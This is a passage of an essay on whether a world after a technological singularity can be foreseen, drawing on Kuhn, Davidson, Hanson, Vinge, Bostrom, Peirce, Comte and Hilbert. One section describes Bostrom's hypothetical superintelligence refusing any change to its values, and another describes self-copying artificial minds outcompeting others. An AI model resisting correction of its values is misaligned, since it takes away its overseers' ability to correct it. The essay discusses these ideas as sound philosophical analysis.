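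Davidson also found the idea of rival points of view paradoxical, because people can tell that two points of view differ only if they can place both on a common map. He noted that Kuhn described pre-revolutionary science brilliantly using post-revolutionary language. Kuhn had said that scientists on either side of a revolution live in different worlds, but Davidson suggested they might be "only words apart". Oprea (2025), in *On the origins of the idea of a conceptual scheme*, complains that Davidson was never clear about his target. Davidson called the idea of a conceptual scheme a dogma of empiricism, but associated it mainly with Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who both opposed empiricism.

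Davidson's argument is about what we could have evidence for, so it leaves open the possibility that an untranslatable language exists without our ever recognising it. Its main weakness for forecasting is that it treats translation as working equally well in both directions. Kuhn could describe Aristotle's physics in modern English, but Aristotle could not have described Einstein's in ancient Greek without many new words. Davidson mentioned such asymmetries only to say that he would neglect them. His argument is a good reason to think that people from the future could explain their world to us, at least in part, but it does not enable us to work out that explanation in advance.

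### Kuhn's later version

Kuhn narrowed his claim over the next thirty years. According to Sankey (1993), in *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability*, incommensurability in 1962 covered differences in methods, observations and concepts between whole paradigms. By the 1980s it meant only that translation fails for a small group of terms that people have to define together, such as "force" and "mass", while most of the vocabulary is unaffected. Kuhn (1983), in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, wrote that he and Feyerabend had each claimed only that some terms of one theory could not be defined in the vocabulary of the other.

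Kuhn later explained these failures of translation by a rule about classification. Under his "no-overlap principle", two kinds in the same scientific vocabulary cannot share members unless one kind includes the other. Nothing is both a dog and a cat, for example, though every dog is an animal. Copernicus's "planet" shares some members with Ptolemy's, but neither includes the other, so an astronomer cannot add the new word to the old vocabulary. McDonough (2003), in *A Rosa Multiflora by Any Other Name*, objects that real sciences routinely break this rule. In the periodic table, carbon and tin belong to the same family but only tin is a metal, and many metals belong to other families. If McDonough is right, Kuhn's examples of failed translation still stand, but the no-overlap principle does not explain them.

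Kuhn also came to think that people get past incommensurability by learning the other paradigm's language, without translating it. He had done this himself in the 1940s while reading Aristotle's books on physics, which at first seemed to him full of nonsense. They began to make sense once he saw that the word translated as "motion" also covered growth, decay and other kinds of change. A forecaster can't learn the language of a future paradigm this way, because its books haven't been written yet.

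The argument therefore holds only for some questions. In 1800 nobody could have asked how many genes a human has, because nobody had the concept of a gene. But people could ask how many children would die before the age of five, and that question has kept its meaning through every change in medicine since. Many questions fall between these two. Someone in 1800 could ask what passes red hair from parents to children, and so refer to genes by what they do without knowing what they are.

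A question can also lose its importance while its meaning stays the same. Many of Newton's contemporaries rejected his theory because it did not explain how bodies attract one another across empty space. Later physicists stopped asking for an explanation, until Einstein supplied one. A forecaster may therefore correctly answer a question that no longer matters by the time the answer is due.

Kuhn thought some standards outlast revolutions. In a postscript to his book, he wrote that an impartial observer could usually tell a later theory from an earlier one by comparing how accurately they predict and how many problems they solve. This allows a modest forecast across a paradigm shift. Whatever replaces today's physics will very probably predict eclipses at least as well, even though nobody can say what its equations will look like.

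### Kurzweil's paradigms

Kurzweil uses "paradigm" much more narrowly. In Sandberg's summary, it is a method of solving a problem, such as making computers more powerful by shrinking the transistors on a chip. Each method allows exponential growth until people have exhausted its potential. A paradigm shift then replaces it with another method, and growth continues. Kurzweil counted five methods in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. He plotted them on one curve of how much calculation a thousand dollars would buy.

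In this sense a paradigm shift supports prediction. The measure means the same thing before and after the shift, so a forecaster can extend the curve without knowing which method comes next. The risk is that no better method turns up. Jet engines replaced propellers and made airliners much faster, but most airliners today fly no faster than those of the 1960s.

Some writers have tried to predict the dates of much larger shifts, closer to Kuhn's revolutions. Sandberg reports that Gerald Hawkins fitted a formula to five "mindsteps", or fundamental changes in human thinking:

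Mₙ = −30,629 + 98,048(1/4 + 1/4² + … + 1/4ⁿ)

Each gap is a quarter as long as the one before. The formula gives 1543, 1926, 2021 and 2045 for the third to sixth steps, and later dates converge on 2053. Five points are far too few to support such a curve, and the choice of points may also be biased, because recent changes look larger to us and we know more about them. Theodore Modis and Kurzweil drew opposite conclusions from the same list of turning points. Modis found that the growth of complexity was about halfway along an S-shaped curve, while Kurzweil found that the rate of paradigm shifts was doubling every decade.

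### Farming and industry

The best evidence about what people can foresee across a great change comes from past changes. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) modelled the world economy over two million years as three periods of steady exponential growth, and added the growth of animal brains for comparison.

| Mode of growth | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode |
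|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140 times |

For a forecaster who relied on the farming era's growth trend, industry would have been as hard to foresee as any singularity. Someone in 1700 who knew that era's doubling time of 909 years would have expected the economy to grow by a factor of 2^(300/909), or about 1.26, by 2000. By common estimates, it grew about a hundredfold.

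Still, there were signs of the change. Hanson points out that farming populations had been growing for several thousand years before they dominated the world economy. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when the economy took about a century to double. An observer might have noticed that something was growing much faster than everything else. But Hanson notes that almost all such fast processes slow down once the size of the economy limits them, so it would have been very hard to tell that science was an exception.

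People who lived before either change could have understood it. In many places foragers lived near farmers for centuries and traded with them, and some took up farming. A hunter who had never seen a field would have had no word for "rent" but could have learned what it meant.

Hanson then asked what another change of the same kind would look like. Dividing the 6.3-year doubling time by each of the three past speed-ups gives a new doubling time of between one and two and a half weeks. In a later version, Hanson spoke of days. The range in weeks is misleadingly precise because it comes from three numbers, one of which is about brains. Hanson also tried adding four exponentials together, which fitted the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent instead of 1.7. This sum gave possible doubling times from less than three weeks to four years.

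His preferred model also makes a prediction that people can now check. In the model, industry draws level with the older economy in 2020. The growth rate that year should be the average of the two modes' rates, about 5.5 percent a year, at which the economy would double in about 12.5 years. Before the pandemic, world output was growing by only about 3 percent a year, a rate at which it would take more than 20 years to double.

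It is not clear that history went in steps. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post based on estimates by the economist Brad DeLong, lists successive doubling times since the year 0 as roughly 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, after which growth slowed. This pattern looks more like fairly steady acceleration than a jump between two fixed speeds. The early figures are too uncertain to settle the matter, because DeLong based them on rough guesses about population. One modeller, in the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, thought the data were so bad that advanced mathematics might reveal no more than an informal argument.

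### Firms that no one person understands

In a September 1998 post titled "Singularity: been there, done that", Damien Sullivan also argued that superhuman intelligence was already here. He had heard that no one person could fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. Companies produce such things by combining many minds through language, writing, money and law. A chief executive is only human, but chooses among options that thousands of people have prepared. Sullivan compared the market to an ocean of minds in which large structures form for a purpose and then dissolve, as when enough people agreed to send someone to the moon and later decided they could not keep it up.

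He concluded that, in terms of superhuman achievements, the singularity had already happened or was under way. He thought that linking brains directly would transform individual lives, but that above that level it would mostly make an existing process more efficient. He allowed that if "singularity" means that a novelist can no longer imagine stories, then humans dissolving into a soup of thinking abilities would count, even if an economist saw only slightly faster growth.

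Sullivan's examples show that people can predict things that no single person understands. Boeing's engineers knew quite accurately how far a 747 would fly because somebody understood each part and could explain it to the people working on the next. The comparison is therefore weaker for a greater mind whose parts no human understands. Companies are also much easier to predict because they are made of people, who want familiar things such as pay and promotion.

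### A horizon that moves

If farming, industry and large companies were each incomprehensible to somebody, then where the singularity lies may depend on the observer. Alexander Chislenko, another of the 1998 commentators, preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because it refers to an observer, can be crossed at many points and always stays out of reach. He thought most people had never understood how modern civilisation develops, so the singularity had already arrived for them, and more and smarter machines would leave them about as confused as before.

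Mike Lorrey, who took part in the mailing-list discussion, went further and claimed that the singularity will always be in the future, because improving technology also improves our intelligence and lets us see further ahead. He argued that people always regard themselves as ordinary humans and whatever lies beyond their view as superhuman.

This works only for people whose understanding keeps up. If change speeds up and a person's understanding does not, the horizon comes closer. Lorrey accepted that this would happen to some people, and expected anyone who fell too many software generations behind to become obsolete. He also expected different groups within the same country to become incomprehensible to each other. His view therefore offers little reassurance to people who have to plan without enhanced brains.

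Vinge still preferred "singularity" to "horizon", even though he had conceded that people greater than human would see a horizon. In the message that Hanson forwarded, he said that one advantage of "horizon" is that it implies change continues. But he thought it sounded too much like past technological changes, which the human mind was naturally flexible enough to accommodate. The word also suggests that the same traveller arrives on the other side, which he doubted.

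His point about flexibility is the stronger of the two. Farming and industry show how well human brains cope with new concepts, but they are poor evidence about a change that might require different brains. The point about identity matters a great deal to anyone hoping to go through the change, but it has little to do with prediction. In Vinge's comparison with an embryo, the embryo can foresee nothing, but a midwife can say roughly when the child will walk and talk because she has seen many other children grow up, whereas nobody has yet seen a human mind grow into a greater one.

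## Whether calling a subject unknowable ends debate

Several of Vinge's critics in 1998 thought that calling the future unknowable was wrong, and also harmful because it gave people an excuse to stop thinking about it. Sandberg made the sharpest complaint, about discussions of the "Transcension", his name for a singularity in which people turn into something completely different and unknowable. He wrote that many of these discussions end when somebody says that we cannot predict anything about the world afterwards, much as believers end an inquiry with "It is the Will of God". He added that the idea made many people feel helpless, because they saw the change as all-powerful and inevitable.

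Hanson repeated the comparison to Vinge and his own complaint about a "mental block". He said many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked people for trying to analyse what comes after a singularity, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those fans. Bostrom also wrote of a mental block. Nielsen gave the name "Defeatist Hypothesis" to the view that new technologies will make possible anything the laws of physics allow, so trying to make predictions is pointless.

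These complaints contain three separate claims. The logical claim is that nothing follows from total ignorance. The practical claim is that people who can foresee nothing have no reason to try to influence the future. The social claim is that people stop discussing a subject when they hear it called "unknowable".

### What follows from total ignorance

If people knew nothing about the world after a singularity, they could not infer that it would be good, bad or even strange. But hardly anyone who calls that world unknowable avoids such inferences. Vinge suggested that we see no sign of alien civilisations because those that have passed through a singularity are too weird for us to interact with. Bostrom disagreed, as he expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. They could not have disagreed about what astronomers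 should expect to see if neither had known anything about superhuman minds. Vinge later conceded in his replies that civilisations destroying themselves would better explain the lack of signs.

The Defeatist Hypothesis starts from a claim about the power of future machines rather than from ignorance, and its conclusion does not follow. Nielsen answered that even if these machines can do everything physics allows, people still have a tremendous amount to find out, because they don't know what physics allows. One of his examples was Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of working out the output of an enormous circuit from a short description of it. Computer scientists have proved that no ordinary computer can solve this problem efficiently, and the proof also applies to a superintelligence's computers.

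### Whether there is still a reason to steer

Bostrom argued that if nobody could know anything about the world after a singularity, aiming for a good one would be pointless, because nobody could tell how present actions would affect that world.

A little arithmetic shows how much ignorance this argument requires. Suppose that people must choose between policies A and B, that the result will be either good or bad, and that a good result is worth V more than a bad one. The expected gain from choosing A is then

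[P(good | A) − P(good | B)] × V

where P(good | A) is the probability of a good result if they choose A. The gain depends on the difference between the two probabilities, however uncertain the result is under either policy. If A gives a 50.1 percent chance of a good result and B gives 50 percent, the result is about as unpredictable as a coin toss whichever policy people choose. Yet if V is eight billion lives, choosing A saves eight million of them on average. Bostrom's conclusion therefore follows only if people cannot tell which policy is even slightly better. Vinge's milder claim, that progress will be less understandable than in the past, comes nowhere near this.

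Even someone who accepted the extreme version would still have decisions to make about the years before the singularity. In his replies, Vinge discussed a danger in those years that he could reason about with some knowledge of arms races and very little knowledge of superhuman minds. He imagined two states with military superintelligence programmes, each convinced that whoever finishes first will win permanently. They spy on each other with ever better technology, and the race speeds up until both sides take very big risks in the last hours. He thought this might be "a real extinction event" and hoped for a slow transition, which would be much safer.

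Bostrom thought that the creators of a superintelligence could steer the future by influencing its values, because it would have the power to rearrange the world to suit those values. The future might therefore contain a small number of "tracks", each ending in a world with as much as possible of something that influential people valued when they built the first superintelligence. He allowed that a serious mistake could produce a machine with values nobody intended. This is the weakest point in his argument, because people still have no reliable way to give a machine exactly the values they intend. But, as he argued, it is also a reason to work on the problem beforehand.

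Chislenko believed in a "Concept Horizon" but drew the opposite practical conclusion from the one Bostrom feared. He wrote that today's technologies would influence how people build the world beyond the horizon, so we have a "historical duty" to create tools for the future we want. He listed research to support, including game theory, secure communication and systems in which many independent agents cooperate.

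### Whether people stop talking

Hanson and Sandberg based the social claim on what they had seen in their own circles, and neither had counted cases. Counting would be difficult because people who decide a subject is pointless leave no record of what they would otherwise have said about it.

The limited record suggests that calling a subject unknowable does not end debate. Vinge's commentators criticised the claim that the future is unknowable more often than any other, and it prompted some of their best arguments. In *Singularity Analysis*, published the same year, even Yudkowsky (1998), one of Vinge's supporters, offered "educated guesses" about life after Vinge's singularity. Vinge never rebuked his fans, and he told Hanson that he liked to speculate about superhumans himself. He said such speculation was a matter of life and death only if the change was gradual, presumably because people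 would otherwise have no time to act on their guesses.

All these people were already keen on the subject, and Hanson had invited the commentators for that reason. Their persistence shows that the word "unknowable" does not stop everyone from discussing a subject, but it is little evidence about a student who heard the word once and took up something else.

Brand (1999), in *The Singularity*, wrote that the mere prospect of a singularity was making people talk about the near future in months and the distant future in years, and treat whatever lay decades away as "not just unknown, but unknowable". He said haste had turned from a vice into a virtue. This effect would be worse than silence, but Brand gave no figures for it, and he was writing at the height of the dot-com boom, when investors had plenty of other reasons to hurry. He urged people to warn about the singularity early and start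 building in correctives.

Sandberg's comparison is also unfair to theologians. Negative theology holds that people can say only what God is not, and Christians, Jews and Muslims have debated it for well over a thousand years. In the twelfth century, the Jewish philosopher Maimonides explained how anyone could learn from denials alone. He imagined people who have heard of ships but don't know what the word means. One learns that a ship is not a mineral, another that it is also not a plant, another that it is also not a flat board, and so on, until the tenth person almost knows what a ship is. Nielsen's exclusions work the same way. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas objected that people who call God living mean more than that he differs from lifeless things.

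People can still argue at length about a subject they have declared unknowable. But no observation could have settled the debate between Maimonides and Aquinas, and people can argue for centuries without learning much about their subject. Critics of the word "unknowable" should worry about such unproductive debate at least as much as about silence.

### Peirce's rule

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave the general principle behind the charge in a lecture of 1898, which appears in Peirce's *Principles of Philosophy* from a manuscript that the editors date to about 1899. To learn, he wrote, a person must want to learn and must not be satisfied with what they already incline to think. From this he derived a rule that he wanted to see on every wall of the city of philosophy: "Do not block the way of inquiry." He listed four familiar ways of breaking it:

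1. Asserting something with absolute confidence. Peirce's example was geometry books that taught a statement about parallel lines as self-evident, although Euclid had been careful to call it only a postulate.
2. Maintaining that people can never know this or that.
3. Maintaining that some element of science is ultimate and inexplicable, because there is nothing beneath it to know. Peirce objected that the only reason to accept such a hypothesis would be that it explains the facts, and calling a fact inexplicable explains nothing.
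4. Holding that some law or truth has found its last and perfect form, so that exceptions cannot happen. Peirce attributed to the astronomer Laplace the remark that stones do not fall from heaven, although meteorites had been falling all along.

Calling something unknowable breaks the rule in the second way. Peirce thought it somewhat risky to say that nobody will know the answer to a question tomorrow. He considered saying that nobody will ever know more hazardous than the Swede Salomon Andrée's 1897 attempt to reach the North Pole by balloon, from which Andrée had not returned.

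Peirce's rule does not favour overconfident forecasters over the sceptics, because the forecasters break it too, in the first way. Warning people of their ignorance can remove an obstacle to inquiry. Chislenko recalled working out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. He observed that people had made the same mistake in earnest about population and then energy use, and that growth in both had slowed. He said they next got excited about expansion into space, then moved on to computer memory and speed before the space trend had time to slow. During the excitement about population or energy, anyone who said that nobody knew how long the growth would continue would have been right, and would have given people a reason to look for what was driving it.

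Peirce also told investigators to consider "the economics of research". A scientist can therefore drop a question that would take too long or cost too much without breaking the rule, as long as she leaves it open for someone with more time or money. The rule is advice about how to treat open questions, and it cannot prove that humans are able to answer all of them.

### Comte and the chemistry of the stars

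Peirce took his example of a subject wrongly called unknowable from the French philosopher Auguste Comte, and most later writers have used it too. In 1835 Comte wrote that people could hope to determine the shapes, distances, sizes and movements of the stars, but that "we would never know how to study by any means their chemical composition" (translated in Hearnshaw 2010, *Auguste Comte's Blunder*). He thought the stars' temperatures would always be hidden too.

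According to the American Institute of Physics' *Comte's Bad Prediction*, Comte reasoned that any investigation of the stars has to come down to simple visual observation. This was nearly right, since light was the only thing from the stars that anyone could then study. But he wrongly assumed that he knew everything an observer could learn from light.

When sunlight passes through a prism, it spreads into a band of colours crossed by dark lines. The German optician Joseph Fraunhofer described these lines in 1814, and in 1823 he reported that the bright stars Sirius and Betelgeuse have different patterns of lines. In 1859 the physicist Gustav Kirchhoff noticed that a pair of dark lines in sunlight lay exactly where glowing sodium gives bright ones. He concluded that sodium in the sun's outer layers was absorbing light of that colour. The next year he and the chemist Robert Bunsen published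 the patterns of many elements, and Kirchhoff then found iron, calcium, magnesium, nickel and chromium in the sun. By 1864 William Huggins and William Miller, observing in London, had described the spectra of some fifty stars. They reported nine elements in the star Aldebaran, though they were wrong about four.

Peirce wrote that the ink on Comte's page was scarcely dry before this happened, but it took about 25 years to learn which elements stars contain and about a century to learn how much of each. Measuring the amounts required physics that did not exist in 1864, including quantum theory and an account of how atoms lose electrons in hot gas. In 1925 the astronomer Cecilia Payne estimated the relative amounts of 18 elements and found that hydrogen and helium far outweighed the rest, which was so unexpected that she doubted the result herself.

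The story is good evidence that a confident "never" can be wrong, but poor evidence that saying "never" blocks inquiry. In Hearnshaw's account, chemists and physicists kept studying the light of flames and sparks throughout the decades after Fraunhofer. The long delay after the 1860s came from gaps in physics. Comte's claim would have done real harm only if researchers had believed it, and Hearnshaw mentions no one who gave up because of it.

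### Ignorabimus

The most famous claim of this kind came from the Berlin physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond, in a lecture to German scientists and physicians, *Ignoramus et ignorabimus* (1872). He argued that about most riddles of the physical world, the scientist says *ignoramus*, "we do not know", and expects that somebody may find out. But about what matter and force are, and how matter gives rise to consciousness, the scientist must say *ignorabimus*, "we shall not know".

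His argument about consciousness was more careful than Comte's about the stars, because he granted future scientists everything he could think of. He supposed that they knew the position and motion of every atom in a brain as accurately as astronomers know those of the planets. They could then explain everything about a person in dreamless sleep, and might even identify which atomic motions accompany the pleasure of music or the pain of an inflamed nerve. But he argued that this knowledge of matter in motion would not show why those motions should feel like anything. Even a mind able to build a copy of Julius Caesar atom by atom, complete with his ambitions, would not understand how the atoms came to think.

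No new instrument could refute du Bois-Reymond's argument as the spectroscope refuted Comte, because the argument already assumes perfect observations. It depends on two premises about explanation. One is that the best possible knowledge of a brain is a list of the positions and motions of its atoms, a picture that physicists have since abandoned. The other is that what du Bois-Reymond found "absolutely and forever inconceivable" must remain so for everyone. People still debate his conclusion despite the change in physics, for example when they argue about whether human minds are cognitively closed to an explanation of consciousness.

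Du Bois-Reymond's claim did not end debate. Smith, in *David Hilbert's Radio Address*, reports that the lecture caused so much controversy that du Bois-Reymond gave another in 1880 to specify which questions he meant. He also did not want people to stop working. He said it would be a great triumph to learn which brain events accompany which experiences, and many neuroscientists now work on this. The historian Merz (1906) summarized du Bois-Reymond's teaching on the greatest problems in four Latin words, which mean "we do not know, we shall not know, let us doubt, let us work".

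The German mathematician David Hilbert gave the best-known answer in a lecture in Paris in 1900, when he declared that "in mathematics there is no ignorabimus" (Latin for "we will not know"). He was convinced that mathematicians can settle every definite problem, either by answering it or by proving that nobody can solve it in the way proposed. He admitted that nobody had proved this, but he called the conviction "a powerful incentive to the worker".

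By 1930 Hilbert was less careful. In a speech in Königsberg, his home city, he recalled Comte's mistake about the stars and, as *Hilbert's Challenge* quotes him, argued that Comte had failed to find an unsolvable problem because "there is no such thing as an unsolvable problem". But Comte's failure to identify one doesn't show that none exist. In a radio version of the speech, Smith reports, Hilbert rejected the "foolish ignorabimus" in natural science as well and ended with the slogan "We must know, we will know."

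The day before the speech, at another meeting in the same city, the logician Kurt Gödel had announced his first incompleteness theorem. It implies that if a consistent set of axioms is strong enough for arithmetic, and a machine could list them, then some true statement about numbers cannot be proved from them. The blog post *Comte and Hilbert* therefore presents Comte's pessimism and Hilbert's optimism as symmetrical mistakes. This is unfair to Hilbert's views in 1900. Gödel's theorem showed that Hilbert could not achieve his plan to find one set of axioms for all of mathematics. But mathematicians can often prove a statement that one set of axioms leaves open by using a stronger set, so the theorem did not produce a problem that nobody can ever settle. A proof that some method must fail was also one of the two kinds of answer Hilbert had asked for. His optimism seems to have helped inquiry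 even where it was mistaken, since Gödel found his theorem while working on questions that Hilbert had posed.

### The cases nobody cites

Hilbert's use of Comte shows a general problem with this kind of evidence. Finding something out refutes the claim that people will never know it, but without a proof nobody can confirm such a claim, because someone might still find the answer later. Suppose a hundred writers each made such a claim in 1835 and scientists have since refuted ten. Even if the other ninety claims are true, a reader who looked only at the settled cases would see ten failures and no successes, and would conclude that such claims are always false.

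Correct claims that something is unknowable attract little attention. We will almost certainly never know what Caesar had for breakfast on the day he crossed the Rubicon, but a historian would not become famous for saying so. Comte's claim about the stars became famous because it was wrong, and Hearnshaw remarks that many of the astronomers who enjoy ridiculing him know nothing of the rest of his philosophy.

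In mathematics, some problems that people dismissed as unsolvable were later proved to be so. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine proposed solutions to several ancient problems, including dividing any angle into three equal parts and constructing a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compasses. It also refused to examine perpetual-motion machines. The Academy had no proof that the constructions were impossible. Pierre Wantzel published one for the angle in 1837, and Ferdinand von Lindemann published one for the circle in 1882. By Peirce's standard the Academy had blocked inquiry, but it had also spared its members from reading many failed solutions.

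A fair test would be to collect every claim from some period that something could never be known, including the forgotten ones, and count how many have been proved wrong so far. That count would be a minimum, because more of the claims might be proved wrong later. The few famous cases show that a philosopher's confidence is weak evidence for a permanent limit, but they don't show how often such limits exist.

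### Claims that leave something to do

The phrase "by any means" made Comte's claim a potential block to inquiry. It covered methods that nobody had thought of, so an astronomer who believed it had no reason to look for one. If Comte had written that nobody knew how to learn a star's chemistry from its light, he would have been right in 1835 and would have identified the problem that Kirchhoff later solved.

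Du Bois-Reymond's claim was as absolute as Comte's, but he said which question he thought was unanswerable, gave an argument that others could attack, and named work that people could do whether or not he was right. A warning about a trend can be useful in the same way if it comes with a reason. If someone doubts that computing power will keep doubling and says that heat is the obstacle, engineers know which problem to work on.

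The sentence that annoyed Sandberg, "We cannot predict anything about the post-singularity world", offers none of this. It covers every question, so people can use it equally well to answer a careful argument or a foolish one. Vinge's phrase "completely unknowable" is easy to use this way, though he didn't do so himself.

Hanson, Vinge's most persistent critic, responded very differently to the milder wording. Once he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally, "though he for some reason still likes to use that word", he stopped complaining that the claim blocked inquiry and began arguing about dates and rates of progress. The charge of blocking inquiry therefore applies mainly to the absolute claim, and to the people who used it to end a conversation.

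## How to study a future that cannot be predicted

People can study a world with superhuman minds even if they think nobody can predict it in any detail. Participants in the 1998 debate ruled out some possibilities, reasoned from what the most powerful minds would want, and compared scenarios. Policy analysts have since developed ways to choose between policies without knowing which future is coming. Each method fails when people lack the knowledge it needs.

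### Exclusion

In 1998, Nielsen ruled out futures that a well-tested theory forbids. Such a limit applies to any mind, however clever, because it doesn't depend on how anyone thinks. His quantum example, the ban on copying unknown states, is now called the no-cloning theorem. William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek published it in 1982, as did Dennis Dieks separately.

The proof is short. A quantum bit can be in state 0, in state 1, or in a combination of both. Suppose a machine copies the two simple states correctly, so that 0 becomes 00 and 1 becomes 11. In quantum mechanics, what a machine does to a combination follows from what it does to the parts. If the machine receives an equal combination of 0 and 1, it must therefore produce

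(|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2

But two separate copies of the original would be

(|00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩ + |11⟩)/2

These states are different. When measured, the two bits of the machine's output always match, whereas the bits of two true copies would differ half the time. So no machine can copy every quantum state, and the proof uses only the rule about combinations.

The theorem still allows perfect copies of ordinary digital data and imperfect copies of unknown quantum states. Vinge expected superhuman minds to copy pieces of themselves, and the theorem doesn't prevent this if they run on digital computers. It would be an obstacle only if a mind depended on the exact quantum state of its parts.

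Nielsen also wanted to use limits from computer science. Some problems get about twice as hard with each bit added to the question. Suppose an n-bit question takes 2ⁿ steps. A computer running at 10⁹⁰ calculations per second, Kurzweil's figure for the whole universe, could answer a 300-bit question in about two seconds. A 360-bit question would take about 75 billion years, more than five times the present age of the universe. However, proofs that a problem is this hard usually concern exact answers to the worst cases. A superhuman mind might need to solve only the easy cases, or might need only a good approximation.

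An exclusion is also only as reliable as the theory behind it. In 1998 the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford argued that some resistance always stops runaway growth, since nothing works perfectly. Vinge answered that some barriers people regard as immutable might be their own misconceptions. An exclusion based on the no-cloning theorem is very reliable, but one based on a rule of thumb about how fast institutions can change is much less so.

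### Goals and competition

Physical limits constrain what greater minds could do. To predict what they would do within those limits, a forecaster can use Bostrom's track hypothesis, that the builders' values will determine where the future ends up. The forecaster lists the values that might guide the first superintelligence and works out, for each one, which arrangement of matter contains the most of what that value favours. Bostrom called this arrangement an attractor because he expected the world to settle into it.

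The forecaster can ignore most of what happens in between, just as someone pouring water into a bowl can say where it will end up without following each drop. If nobody knows which value will win, the method gives several possible end states, but some predictions hold for most of them. For example, nearly any ambitious goal is easier with more matter and energy, so a superintelligence would probably spread through space whether it wanted to produce pleasure or mathematics.

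The method also depends on the winning value staying the same. Bostrom thought we should not expect a sufficiently intelligent being to revolt and choose a worthier purpose. He thought a superintelligence could have the sole aim of turning the universe into park benches, though he found it hard to imagine why anybody would build one. Such a machine would judge any proposed change to its values by how many benches would result, so it would normally refuse.

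That argument covers only changes that the machine chooses. Its values could also change through copying errors, damage or interference by someone else. If each generation of machines passes on its values intact with probability 0.999, the chance that the original values survive a thousand generations is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. In that case the founders' values would be a poor guide to the end state, and a forecaster would have to ask which changes tend to last.

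Hanson's approach suits that question better because it starts from competition, which can be analyzed without understanding what artificial minds are thinking. Where many agents compete, those that multiply fastest come to dominate, whatever their creators intended. Suppose that 1 percent of a population of artificial minds spend their income on copying themselves and so grow by 10 percent a year, while the others grow by 5 percent. The fast copiers will make up about half the population after 100 years and about 99 percent after 200. In 1994 Hanson had applied similar reasoning to computer copies of human minds. He argued that if employers can cheaply copy a good worker, the supply of workers will grow until wages fall close to the cost of running one more copy.

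Competition has this effect only if copies inherit the trait that helps them multiply and nobody stops them from multiplying. A government could tax or ban copying, and a single dominant power could end the competition. Bostrom accepted that economic reasoning would make competing superhuman agents partly predictable, but he suspected there might be only one such agent. Anyone using either method therefore has to judge first how concentrated power will be.

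Predictions about trade between humans and machines also depend on whether each side needs the other. Benford expected that any minds that advanced beyond human view would still need protection for their physical supplies, and so would have to deal with the rest of humanity. Vinge thought they would soon have their own infrastructure. If he was right, humans would have much less to bargain with, and today's economics would be a weaker guide.

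### Porter's matrix and Vinge's futures without a singularity

When nobody can settle such questions, people can at least work out what each answer would lead to. Mitchell Porter, who took part in the 1998 discussion, proposed doing this systematically by gathering all the singularity scenarios, including those in which no singularity happens, and finding the assumptions on which they differ. Each assumption answers a question, and each question becomes one axis of a matrix. Each cell is then a possible set of answers, and an empty cell is a set that nobody has developed into a scenario.

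For example, one could ask whether anyone builds superhuman minds, whether there are several of them, and whether the change takes decades or months. These three questions give eight cells, one for each combination of answers. Some are empty because their answers contradict each other, such as when nobody builds superhuman minds but there are several of them. Others might be empty because writers have neglected them, perhaps including the cell in which several such minds appear but the world still takes decades to change.

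Each yes-or-no question doubles the number of cells, so ten questions give 1,024, and most people could not keep even a tenth of them in mind. Vinge liked this "spreadsheet" approach for the singularity, but he noted that other scenario work benefits from concentrating on three or four scenarios and a few wild cards. The matrix also leaves out any question that nobody has thought to ask. A diplomat who drew one up in 1930 might have covered every combination of alliances and trade policies and still have had no axis for nuclear weapons.

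Vinge took the opposite approach in a talk in San Francisco in February 2007. He changed one big assumption and followed it for 50,000 years. In his notes, Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, he wrote that events after a singularity are "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm", which makes long-term thinking impractical if one is coming. So he returned to his 1998 idea that very large software projects keep failing. In this version, demand for faster machines dries up, and Moore's law ends even though no physical barrier is in sight. He called this period the Age of Failed Dreams and listed warning signs of it. He then described three ways in which history might go on:

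- In "A Return to MADness", environmental stress pushes countries back into nuclear confrontation, and one "bad afternoon" destroys civilisation. MAD stands for mutually assured destruction, the policy of deterring an attack by threatening to annihilate the attacker.
- In "The Golden Age", education and communication make people wiser, population falls peacefully, and everyone enjoys a high standard of living. A summary of the talk, the Long Now Foundation's *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007), gives a stable population of around 3 billion.
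- In "The Wheel of Time", civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. Its heroes are archaeologists and people who search old software for lost tools.

Vinge thought the Wheel of Time much more plausible than the Golden Age, but he gave no probabilities, and his main advice, to build self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, did not depend on them. He argued that we can't tell how dangerous nuclear deterrence or environmental change is, because we have only one civilisation to observe. Similarly, a person can't tell which diet is healthiest from their own life alone, so doctors rely on studies that follow thousands of people for decades. The settlements would make humanity harder to wipe out, and over the centuries they could learn from one another's disasters by radio. He admitted that the plan was also risky, since any technology that makes it cheap to reach space is close to being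 a weapon of mass destruction.

This is a good use of scenarios. Vinge could see that the same policy would help in all three without knowing which one would happen. But he had chosen the three scenarios himself, and a policy that does well in all of them might do badly in a fourth.

### Robust decision making

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND, an American research organisation, develops a more thorough way to look for such policies. Their method, robust decision making, is for deep uncertainty, in which people cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the values for judging outcomes. This goes beyond Knight's uncertainty, in which only the probabilities are missing.

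Analysts and decision-makers first agree on a list of policies, a list of uncertain factors and some measures of success. A computer then calculates how each policy would do under hundreds or thousands of combinations of those factors. The analysts pick a policy that does reasonably well in most of these futures, search for the futures in which it does badly, change the policy to cope with them, and repeat the calculations. They don't look for the policy that is best in the most likely future, because people disagree about which future that is.

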